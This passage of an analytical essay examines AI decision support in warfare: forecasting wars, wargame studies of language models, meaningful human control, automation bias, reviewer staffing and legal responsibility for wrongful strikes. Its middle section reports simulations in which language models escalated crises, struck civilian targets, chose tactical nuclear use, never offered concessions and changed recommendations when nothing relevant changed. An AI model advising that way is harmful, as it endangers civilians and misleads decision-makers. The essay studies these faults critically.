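One of his arguments is that wars have no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Because the meaning of success varies so much between wars, and even during one, he doubts that patterns in past wars reveal much about the next. Data on tanks, budgets and populations also leave out morale, will and luck, which often decide who wins.

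Renic is more worried that software will lead people to ask the wrong questions. During the Vietnam War, American officials relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or wrong, and they underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. In 2011, a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted NATO's military victory over Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, which was never in doubt. Libya then fell apart politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. Renic thinks a war's success has to include the peace that follows. He thinks it is a moral and political question what makes a peace just and how much should be sacrificed for it.

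He also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive when they might do better to stay put. A screen full of options for limited strikes could similarly encourage a leader to act, especially if it doesn't also list waiting as an option.

The Libyan case is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. People asked too narrow a question in 2011 without using AI, and they could ask a model what Libya would be like five years after Gaddafi fell. But that answer would be much less certain than a forecast of the military result, so leaders might give more attention to a confident figure for victory than to a vague warning about militias. Renic's argument is strongest against that use of a forecast.

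### The case for AI advice

A devil's advocate could argue that people already make these decisions badly without AI, with what Renic himself calls a "dismal historical record". Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses, and have gone to war out of fear, revenge and frustration. An adviser that made fewer such mistakes could save a great many lives even if it were far from perfect. Career concerns, which wouldn't affect software, may also keep officials from voicing doubts about a war.

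When leaders consider using force, senior commanders tell them which military options exist and how each might turn out. The advocate can propose that AI help the commanders do this without proposing that it choose a war or even recommend one. Software could help in at least three ways.

AI could let commanders consider more plans. US Army guidance allows a commander with very little time to have the staff develop just one course of action, often chosen by intuition. A program that had already checked dozens of plans against the terrain, weather and available forces could show the commander a better one. Software could also draw diagrams of how each plan might unfold, which would help commanders notice gaps in their understanding. A watch that records sleep and heart rate could warn commanders when they are too tired to think clearly. This use requires no military forecast, but commanders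 may reasonably object to their superiors seeing the data.

All three uses are meant to sharpen an experienced person's intuition. That is a good aim for tactics, because officers can practise them in exercises and find out what went wrong. It is harder to achieve for a decision to start a war, because hardly any leader has made enough such decisions to develop reliable intuition.

Letting software warn against wars but never encourage them may not be safer. Renic points out that experts have also been too pessimistic about the victims of aggression. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. A model that relied on the size of each army would probably have made the same mistake, and if Ukraine's leaders had believed it, they might have surrendered.

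The two sides could agree on much in practice. Both could accept using software to examine how a war might go wrong, what each definition of success would require, and which assumptions the plan depends on. Renic wants governments to keep some "slack" in the process, meaning time for political, legal and moral argument, even when this slows the decision. Software could create some of that time by finishing the staff work sooner, as long as leaders did not use the time saved to attack earlier.

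### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated conflicts. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises two of the first prominent studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

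In Drinkall's 2025 benchmark, all three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets. The benchmark adapted Rivera and colleagues' method. In each crisis, one model played all six governments for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per government per turn. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military functions) a fixed death toll, such as 5 for a bridge or 210 for a hospital, based on three real attacks.

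The average toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crises to 27.7 in the last five. The toll for each target never changed, so the increase must have come from a shift towards deadlier kinds of target. Llama 3.1 chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5, though only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. These strikes were few compared with the 252 actions possible in each crisis, but even one deliberate bombing of a hospital full of patients is a war crime.

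Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent that the change was accidental.

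In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on or near the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents in which the game escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

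Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. In games without a deadline it was restrained, and it lost all four that it played against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, and won six of the eight against other models. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. If deadlines do have this effect, a model that passes a safety test set in a slow-moving crisis could still give reckless advice when time is short.

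Governments are more likely to use models as advisers than as leaders. The newest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests eight models as advisers by asking them to recommend a course of action to a named country. The team varied the country and the wording in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to every model five times. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge contractors, but the team has published its scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the results.

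In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, at 58 per cent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark cannot show whether this reflects North Korea's real strategic position or a stereotype about it.

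When each escalation question was put to a model five times, with the options in a different order each time, only 43 per cent of the questions got the same answer every time. That is a strict standard, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 44 per cent of questions. But such a model would still change its answer about one time in seven with no new information, and a human adviser who did that on whether to threaten nuclear war would soon be dismissed.

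### What simulations can show about advice to leaders

These experiments are useful for comparing models and exposing their faults. If a model's recommendation changes when nothing relevant has changed, users have a reason not to rely on a single answer from it. One such fault can be found without a war game. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

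The results can't be used to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, because the models' choices depend partly on the scenarios and lists of options that the researchers wrote. For example, every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive. Drinkall's study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether officers playing the same game would have hit fewer civilian targets. Payne points out that nobody knows how strong the human taboo against nuclear weapons is, because history only includes crises in which it held.

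The lack of concessions would be a serious fault in an adviser. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Payne's models never made that kind of move. The nuclear benchmark cannot show whether newer models would suggest such a deal, because its escalation scenarios do not include a deal among their options, which run from no escalation to nuclear use.

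None of the three experiments tested what leaders would do with a model's advice. Leaders might reject a reckless recommendation at once or become slightly more willing to consider it. Researchers could find out by giving experienced officials the same crisis, showing AI advice to a randomly chosen half, and comparing the two groups' decisions. They should make some of the advice deliberately bad to see whether the officials notice.

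As a simpler precaution, a staff that already uses a model can ask it the same question 20 times, changing the order of the options and leaving the deadline out of half the versions, and give the leader all the answers. If 12 answers are for a blockade and 8 are for talks, the leader should see that split, because an officer who asked only once might have reported either as the model's advice.

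## What meaningful human control requires of a recommending tool

Meaningful human control is a standard under which people do more than formally approve a decision to use force. They understand the decision, can change it and can answer for it. An officer who sees one recommendation and a button marked "accept" may have very little basis for deciding. A leader who learns that a model recommended a blockade 12 times and talks 8 times can choose between the two, though she may still choose badly. The standard is meant to distinguish these cases.

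### From autonomous weapons to recommending tools

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The group included the word "meaningful" because somebody nominally controls almost every weapon. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes later argued that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts them does not have meaningful control.

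In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Bode (2025) describes human control over the use of force as a principle now recognised in several international initiatives. People agree much less about what "meaningful human control" means. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls the term contentious, partly because what counts as "meaningful" is subjective and ambiguous.

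Meaningful human control also makes sense as a standard for tools that never fire anything. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that a system that labels ships friendly or hostile may lead somebody further down the chain to attack one. In their definition, people make all the moral decisions (those that affect human values) and have the time, information and awareness to make them. A machine may carry out a moral decision people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its operators chose. But an uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any "threat" may have some freedom to interpret the order, and van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is unclear.

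Their definition also excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every tool that recommends targets, because recommendations are meant to influence the outcome. A more workable requirement is that the person can recognise a wrong recommendation and is free to decide otherwise.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their version for technology has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

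A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here includes the people and procedures as well as the software. One way to test this is to change a relevant fact and see whether the result changes. If a field hospital moves into the yard of the pumping station, the station should drop down the target list, or at least carry a warning. If neither happens, the commander's concern for patients has no effect on the decision.

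The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what its effects might be. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. An engineer who knows the model thoroughly but thinks its targets are not her responsibility does not meet this condition, nor does a commander who accepts full responsibility but does not know what the priority score measures.

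Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so it depends on which reasons count as relevant. Software could respond perfectly to a commander's wish for revenge, which is a human reason but not a moral one. For a targeting tool, the relevant reasons include at least the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the commander can add limits for the particular operation.

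### In the loop without control

Most public discussion uses a simpler test, based on where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after somebody approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless somebody stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving or being able to stop it.

A decision-support system by definition has a person in the loop, because a person formally makes the decision. It therefore meets any requirement that a person be in the loop, however little that person understands. When Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", he was saying that a person is in the loop. According to Lyngaas, American law requires little more. It makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process the military may use AI.

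Suppose software ranks a pumping station ninth of 60 targets, and an officer accepts the recommendation. A week earlier, an aid agency opened a vaccination clinic in the station's front building and sent the coordinates to a military liaison office, but the office's list does not feed into the software. The officer would have cared about the clinic but has no way to learn of it, so the process fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition, because nobody involved understands how the parts of the process work together. The officer doesn't know that the ranking counts only military value, the engineer who designed the ranking assumed that somebody else would check for clinics, and the liaison clerk assumes that targeters read the list.

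A machine can also meet both conditions without a person approving each action. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot. If the captain has tested the gun, knows which objects it misidentifies as missiles and switches it on only in empty sea, she has more control over it than the night-shift officer has over the target list.

The loop test has practical advantages. An inspector can establish fairly quickly whether software can launch an attack by itself, but finding out what an officer understood at the time is much harder. Requiring approval also creates at least one chance to stop a mistake. The test is a reasonable minimum for a weapon, but it cannot distinguish a well-run recommending tool from a badly run one.

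The Army targeter whom Katrina Manson describes clicking "accept, accept, accept" was in the loop throughout. Her wider point, as GZERO Media summarises it, is that the work beneath commanders' decisions now moves so fast that they are becoming less able to cross-check it. Her account of the targeter is a single anecdote, and we cannot tell from it whether the targets were good, but even if they all were, his clicking did not contribute to that.

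Witnesses gave members of Congress a similar warning at a hearing on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir, the organisations best placed to say how often officers reject Maven's proposals.

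### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias and aversion to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer trust a targeting tool more without helping her spot its mistakes.

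*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the starkest results. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures in a row for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

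| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They were usually right at first, so the robot, which contradicted them at random, was usually wrong when it did.

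Even a robot that did not seem human had this effect. In the online experiment, participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box disagreed with them. Participants were also more likely to change their answers when they were unsure. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 49 per cent among those who changed their answers and 66 per cent among those who did not. A targeter would therefore presumably defer most in ambiguous cases, where a check is most needed.

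These experiments do not show that officers would reverse two-thirds of their judgements. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Following an adviser who disagrees can also be sensible, if the adviser is good. The participants could not discover that theirs was useless, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. But targeters often have to wait for that information too, and may never get it.

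Moral advice can have a similar effect. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. Each cadet chose, received advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again.

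Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The robot persuaded 20 of 41 and the human 10 of 21, about the same proportion. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answers. The advice contained no new facts. In terms of the earlier example of the delayed brigade, it changed the weight the cadets gave to a civilian death but not the predictions.

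No group went without advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The human adviser influenced cadets as much as the software did, which suggests that they are open to advice from any source. Software is still a particular danger because one model can shift decisions at every headquarters in the same direction, while human advisers are likely to differ.

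The newest study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), is more reassuring. It compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training can reduce the risk. That is a good reason not to apply Holbrook's percentages to trained officers. But trained officers can still show automation bias, and the study also warns that decisions at the top of a military organisation can cause separate failures. For example, if a general wants a thousand targets by morning, a well-trained officer may know she should look more closely but not have time.

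### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an officer needs thirty minutes to review one target properly by looking at the latest imagery, consulting the no-strike list and reading whatever counts against an attack. Reviewing a thousand targets a day would then take 500 hours of work, which would require about 21 officers on duty at all times.

| Targets a day | Hours of review | People working at every hour | Staff needed on eight-hour shifts |
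|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 171 | about 7 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 21 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | about 104 | 313 |

The top row is the average number of targets struck each day in the Iran campaign, and the bottom row is Maven's reported capacity. A force that can strike 342 targets a day can surely find 22 reviewers, plus some extra to cover leave and illness. If its officers have no time to look at an average day's targets, that is mainly because someone chose not to staff the work.

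The number of reviewers can also determine how long each target is reviewed. A team of 20, roughly the size of the targeting cell in the Army's Maven exercises, has 160 working hours a day. Even if the team did nothing but review targets, it would have under ten minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and under two minutes at 5,000.

Nobody has to review all 5,000 nominations if the force has aircraft for only a few hundred, though the software's ranking may then determine which ones a person looks at. A staff sized for the average day, with time for 342 thirty-minute reviews, would have about ten minutes per target on a day with 1,000 strikes. Planners who choose when a war starts can avoid this by reviewing the opening day's targets beforehand.

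The thirty-minute review time is only an illustration. Confirming a tank in an open field might take five minutes, while reviewing a building with several occupants could take a day. A commander can measure during an exercise how long careful reviews take, then limit the number of targets to what the staff can review carefully, or hire more reviewers.

### What a reviewer needs

Control therefore requires time, but time alone isn't enough. In Holbrook's experiments, participants could view the picture for as long as they wanted, but more time couldn't help them because the symbol was gone and they had nothing else to consult.

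A reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not use. The night-shift officer could have found the clinic by checking the liaison office's list, but not by studying the software's score for longer. This evidence has to be easy to reach. If the score is on the main screen and the aid agencies' list is in another system with its own password, most officers will probably look only at the score.

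The tool should show its uncertainty about the specific case. The robot in Holbrook's study told participants that it was fallible, and they deferred to it anyway, so a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help much. A note such as "One source, latest image 14 months old, two analysts disagreed" gives an officer something to investigate. The case against an attack should appear beside the case for it, because an officer who has to look for doubts will often not find them.

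The reviewer must have the authority to refuse. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who must make a decision with too little time or information, such as a passenger who is suddenly handed control of a self-driving car in difficult traffic. These people take the blame for faults in a system they never really controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. Even a targeting officer with enough time and information could be in a similar position if refusing a target requires a written justification and a call to a superior, while accepting takes one click. The tool should require equal effort for both. If the reviewer runs out of time, the target should stay unapproved, except where waiting would put people in immediate danger.

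Reviewers also need practice in refusing recommendations. An officer who has accepted 400 good ones in a row is poorly prepared to catch a bad one. Airport screeners have a similar problem because they rarely see a real weapon, so some scanners insert false images of weapons into the pictures of passengers' bags. A targeting staff could plant faulty target nominations in its exercises. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the commander knows that they miss many errors of that kind. The results would also help explain a low refusal rate, which could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking. Planting faults in a live target list would be much more dangerous, because one might get past review and reach a pilot.

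Holbrook and colleagues suggest two other remedies, based on a study of meal planning. The tool could make people think before it shows its advice, or give advice only on request. The evidence for the first is mixed. Holbrook's participants and the cadets had all recorded an answer before any advice arrived, yet they changed about half or more of their answers after disagreement or advice. A recorded first answer is useful mainly because it shows where an officer changed her mind, so that a colleague can ask why.

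Giving advice only on request doesn't suit a tool that finds targets, because an officer can't form a view about a building she has never heard of. The tool could still show her the imagery first, without a label or score, and have her record what she sees. If she writes "school" and the software has labelled the building "barracks", the disagreement should go to a second person with access to other evidence.

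### Control through design and procurement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus on the person who approves the target. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues look for concerns about human agency across a system's whole lifecycle. In *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Nadibaidze and Bode (2026) therefore address their practical advice to policymakers and developers as well as users.

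Their approach makes sense because an officer on shift can do little about most of the conditions in the previous section. An engineer decided whether the screen would show the date of the latest image, a procurement official could have refused to buy a tool that didn't show it, and a general decided how many reviewers to employ. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that identifies 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war through to the final attack. They conclude that no single person makes the moral decision and that control emerges from many people's actions over time.

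This kind of control depends on information passing between the stages. In remarks for a UN exchange in June 2026, Bode (2026) called for channels that carry knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, and for organisations that are open to feedback. The Minab records, in which an analyst's note never reached the targeting database, show how important such a channel can be. Feedback also has to reach the developers. If reviewers keep rejecting targets for the same reason, an engineer should hear about it and correct the model.

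Control at the design stage cannot replace control at the time of an attack. An official who approved the software two years ago could not have known that a clinic would open last week. Her understanding of the tool may also be out of date if it now runs on a different language model, as Maven does. A force that relies on lifecycle control would have to repeat its tests after each such change and tell users what has changed.

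Another danger is that everyone in a long chain will assume that control lies elsewhere, as the engineer and the clerk did in the clinic example. The tracing condition helps because it requires a particular person who understands how the parts work together. An armed force could name that person for each tool and give them the power to withdraw it from use.

### Limits set before use

Devitt proposes a different way to make up for the lack of time during an operation. She borrows from medicine, where a patient can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive" that authorises what an autonomous system may do when no person could follow events closely enough to decide.

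Devitt argues that soldiers can practise giving first aid or recognising a target until they do it quickly, but careful moral reasoning cannot be sped up much, so it has to happen earlier. Before writing a directive, commanders would work with the system in trials and simulations run at a speed that suits human thought. They could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and examine its choices one at a time, or compress a submarine drone's three-month patrol into an afternoon. They would then consult experts and write the directive, setting out what the system may do. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the directive allowed.

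A directive for a recommending tool could specify the kinds of target the software may nominate, the area and dates, and how old its evidence may be. Suppose the directive excludes any fixed target without an image from the past 30 days, and this removes 600 of 1,000 nominations a day. At thirty minutes each, the remaining 400 take 200 hours to review, which requires about 8 people on duty around the clock instead of 21. Excluded targets can return to the list when somebody obtains a new image.

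The medical comparison is weaker for attacks approved in advance, because a patient's directive concerns her own body, while a commander's puts other people at risk who had no say in it. Van Diggelen and colleagues also note that deciding earlier leaves more time for moral deliberation but means knowing less about the situation in which the decision will apply. Suppose a directive allows attacks on lorries using a certain road at night, because only the army drives there after dark. If a bridge collapses elsewhere and refugees start using the road, the directive permits attacks its writers would never have approved.

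Writers of a directive can guard against some surprises, for example by requiring the tool to stop when traffic on the road changes sharply. They can't guard against changes that nobody thought of or that the sensors don't detect. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such contracts to meet ethical and legal concerns. She offers a method for writing directives but doesn't specify what they should contain.

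She also designed the proposal for autonomous systems, some of which act before a person could respond. A recommending tool has to wait for a person, so its users have less need to approve attacks in advance. They can use a directive to limit what the software may recommend and still have an officer examine each target it does recommend. The directive should expire after a short period, perhaps two weeks, or sooner if a ceasefire begins or people start returning to the area. The commander would then have to reassess the situation before renewing it.

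## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

Suppose a commander renews a directive allowing night attacks on lorries along a road. She does not check who has used the road recently, and the software recommends a strike that kills a refugee family. People may ask whether she is to blame (moral responsibility), whether anyone committed a crime (criminal liability), whether her superiors should have stopped her (command responsibility), and whether her government owes the relatives compensation (state responsibility). Each kind of responsibility has its own conditions.

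### Four kinds of responsibility

In a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, Devitt sets out conditions for moral blame. A person's action must be a significant cause of the harm, and it must be faulty, meaning that the person intended harm, was reckless (foresaw harm and did nothing to prevent it) or was negligent (did not consider harm that was probable). The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone who had the wrong information is not to blame, unless their own actions kept them from getting the right information. The commander could have asked for recent images of the road, so she is probably to blame.

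Criminal liability is narrower. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and normally requires both intent and knowledge. A commander who sincerely believes that the lorries carry soldiers has neither. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Neither standard covers negligence, although a country's own military law may punish an officer who neglects her duties.

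An American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Devitt cites Miller's argument that commanders need enough control over AI-enabled weapons to meet this duty, which may mean extra limits or supervision where many civilians live. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so if a strike goes wrong because of a software fault and no subordinate had a criminal state of mind, a commander cannot be liable under it, however badly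 she supervised her forces.

A state is responsible for any conduct of its armed forces that breaks one of its international obligations, even if they disobeyed orders or no individual is found guilty. The refugees' relatives would only have to show that the force failed to take feasible precautions. If the force took every feasible precaution and the strike was otherwise lawful, the state has broken no rule and owes nothing.

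States sometimes pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the computerised Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but never accepted legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

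In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Some learning machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control to that degree.
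3. In those cases, neither the makers nor the operators are responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), nine years before the paper on respect discussed earlier:

1. Fighting justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths that result.
2. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, the candidates are its programmers, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon.
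3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users of the risk, or if the weapon made a choice they could not have predicted.
4. The officer is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
5. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. Therefore using such weapons is wrong.

Both arguments depend on how much a person must be able to predict to be held responsible. The owner of a dog that has bitten two people is responsible if it bites a third, even if she could not have known whom it would bite. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that its choices are unpredictable seems to be in a similar position. Sparrow considered this reply but thought that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

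With a decision-support system, a person chooses the attack, so Sparrow's reason for excusing the officer does not apply, though Matthias's concern about prediction and control still can. If the screen shows that the latest image of a building is four years old and the officer approves a strike anyway, she is responsible. If the screen shows no date, and she has no way to find one and no reason to suspect a problem, she does not meet Devitt's condition that a person must understand the situation to be blameworthy.

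That would be a responsibility gap only if nobody else were at fault either. Often somebody is, such as the manager who removed the date from the screen to make room for more targets. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people make small, excusable mistakes. For example, an analyst files a warning under the wrong one of two similar place names, a database team with money for only half its updates reasonably starts with another region, and an engineer reasonably assumes that somebody has checked the entries. Together these mistakes cause the bombing of a clinic. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

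Devitt, following the political scientist Neta Crawford, argues that military organisations, as well as individuals, bear moral responsibility. An organisation can make amends by admitting what happened, compensating the relatives and changing how analysts file warnings. Critics object that it cannot feel guilt, but that is a stronger argument against punishing it than against demanding amends. A senior officer who knew that warnings often got lost, and had the authority to fix this, may also be personally to blame.

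### The officer as a crumple zone

Formal approval can also make it too easy to blame the person who gave it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators in this position. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she points out that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the reputations of the people who built it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

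One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Investigators laid much of the blame on the control room operators, who had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But an indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

Devitt expects something similar in war. She says armed forces tend to blame harm to civilians on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. She adds "cooked apples", good people whom the military puts in situations where they can hardly make good decisions. She thinks the public is likely to punish operators in this position after an incident, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the AI systems face little accountability. The operators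 may also become detached from their work, or suffer moral injury from being part of a system that did wrong.

Crawford's work suggests why organisations find this explanation convenient. She distinguishes genuine accidents from harm that planners foresee and accept as a military necessity, and from "systemic" collateral damage, which results from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. She argues that people often mistake systemic harm for accidents. If the same gap between two databases causes three wrongful strikes, disciplining the officers involved does not close it.

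An officer can also use the idea of a crumple zone to avoid blame she deserves. If she had ten minutes for each file and opened none, she kept herself uninformed. Safety investigators use a "substitution test" to judge whether a competent person in the same position would have made the same mistake. An armed force could give the faulty file to 20 trained officers with the same screen and amount of time. If 18 approve the strike, the process is mostly at fault, but if only 2 do, the original officer is more responsible. The officers must not know that the file is faulty, because people look harder when they expect an error.

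Devitt also proposes finding such problems before anyone dies. Researchers would add questions about responsibility to the interviews they already use to study how people make difficult decisions, and armed forces would treat the psychological risks of working with AI as a workplace safety issue. If several targeters say they feel answerable for scores they cannot check, their commander learns that the process is faulty.

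### Whether limits set in advance keep responsibility clear

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot comply with the rule of distinction. He argues that the rule regulates how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves, and that it determines when, where and under what restrictions a commander may deploy a weapon.

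This view offers a reply to Matthias and Sparrow. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the kinds of target, and then activates the weapon, has made a decision she can answer for, even if nobody gives the weapon further instructions. Wood points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system covers anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radars. Few people think that firing one leaves nobody responsible. The reply is even stronger for a tool that recommends targets, because an officer also examines each target.

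An error that nobody could have foreseen is a harder case. Suppose a commander allows software to nominate rocket launchers as targets in a stretch of desert with no villages. Her staff have tested it there for six months and require a same-day image of each target. One evening, an unusual combination of dust and low sun makes a row of beekeepers' trailers look like launchers, both to the software and to the officer who checks the image, and the resulting strike kills four people.

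The limits make it clear who decided to use the software there. She has to explain her decision, help the investigators and stop using the tool until somebody understands the error. But if the tests were adequate, she is not to blame for the deaths, much as an artillery officer is not to blame when a shell lands short because of an undetectable flaw in the casing. If nobody did wrong, the deaths are a terrible accident rather than a responsibility gap.

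An error can be foreseeable, though, even if nobody foresaw that particular one. Suppose tests show that 1 in 200 of the targets that pass review is civilian, and a force attacks 5,000. Its commander should expect about 25 wrongful attacks, even though she cannot know which. She is responsible for accepting that number, and for not reducing it if she could have. A commander who never had the tool tested cannot excuse its errors as unforeseeable either. Wood's approach therefore keeps responsibility clear only if whoever sets the limits also knows how often the tool fails and how many times the force will use it.

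### Who must take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These duties fall on planners because planners have the intelligence, the choice of weapons and usually the time. A pilot who receives coordinates often has none of these. But an attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and this duty falls on anyone who can still stop it, including the pilot.

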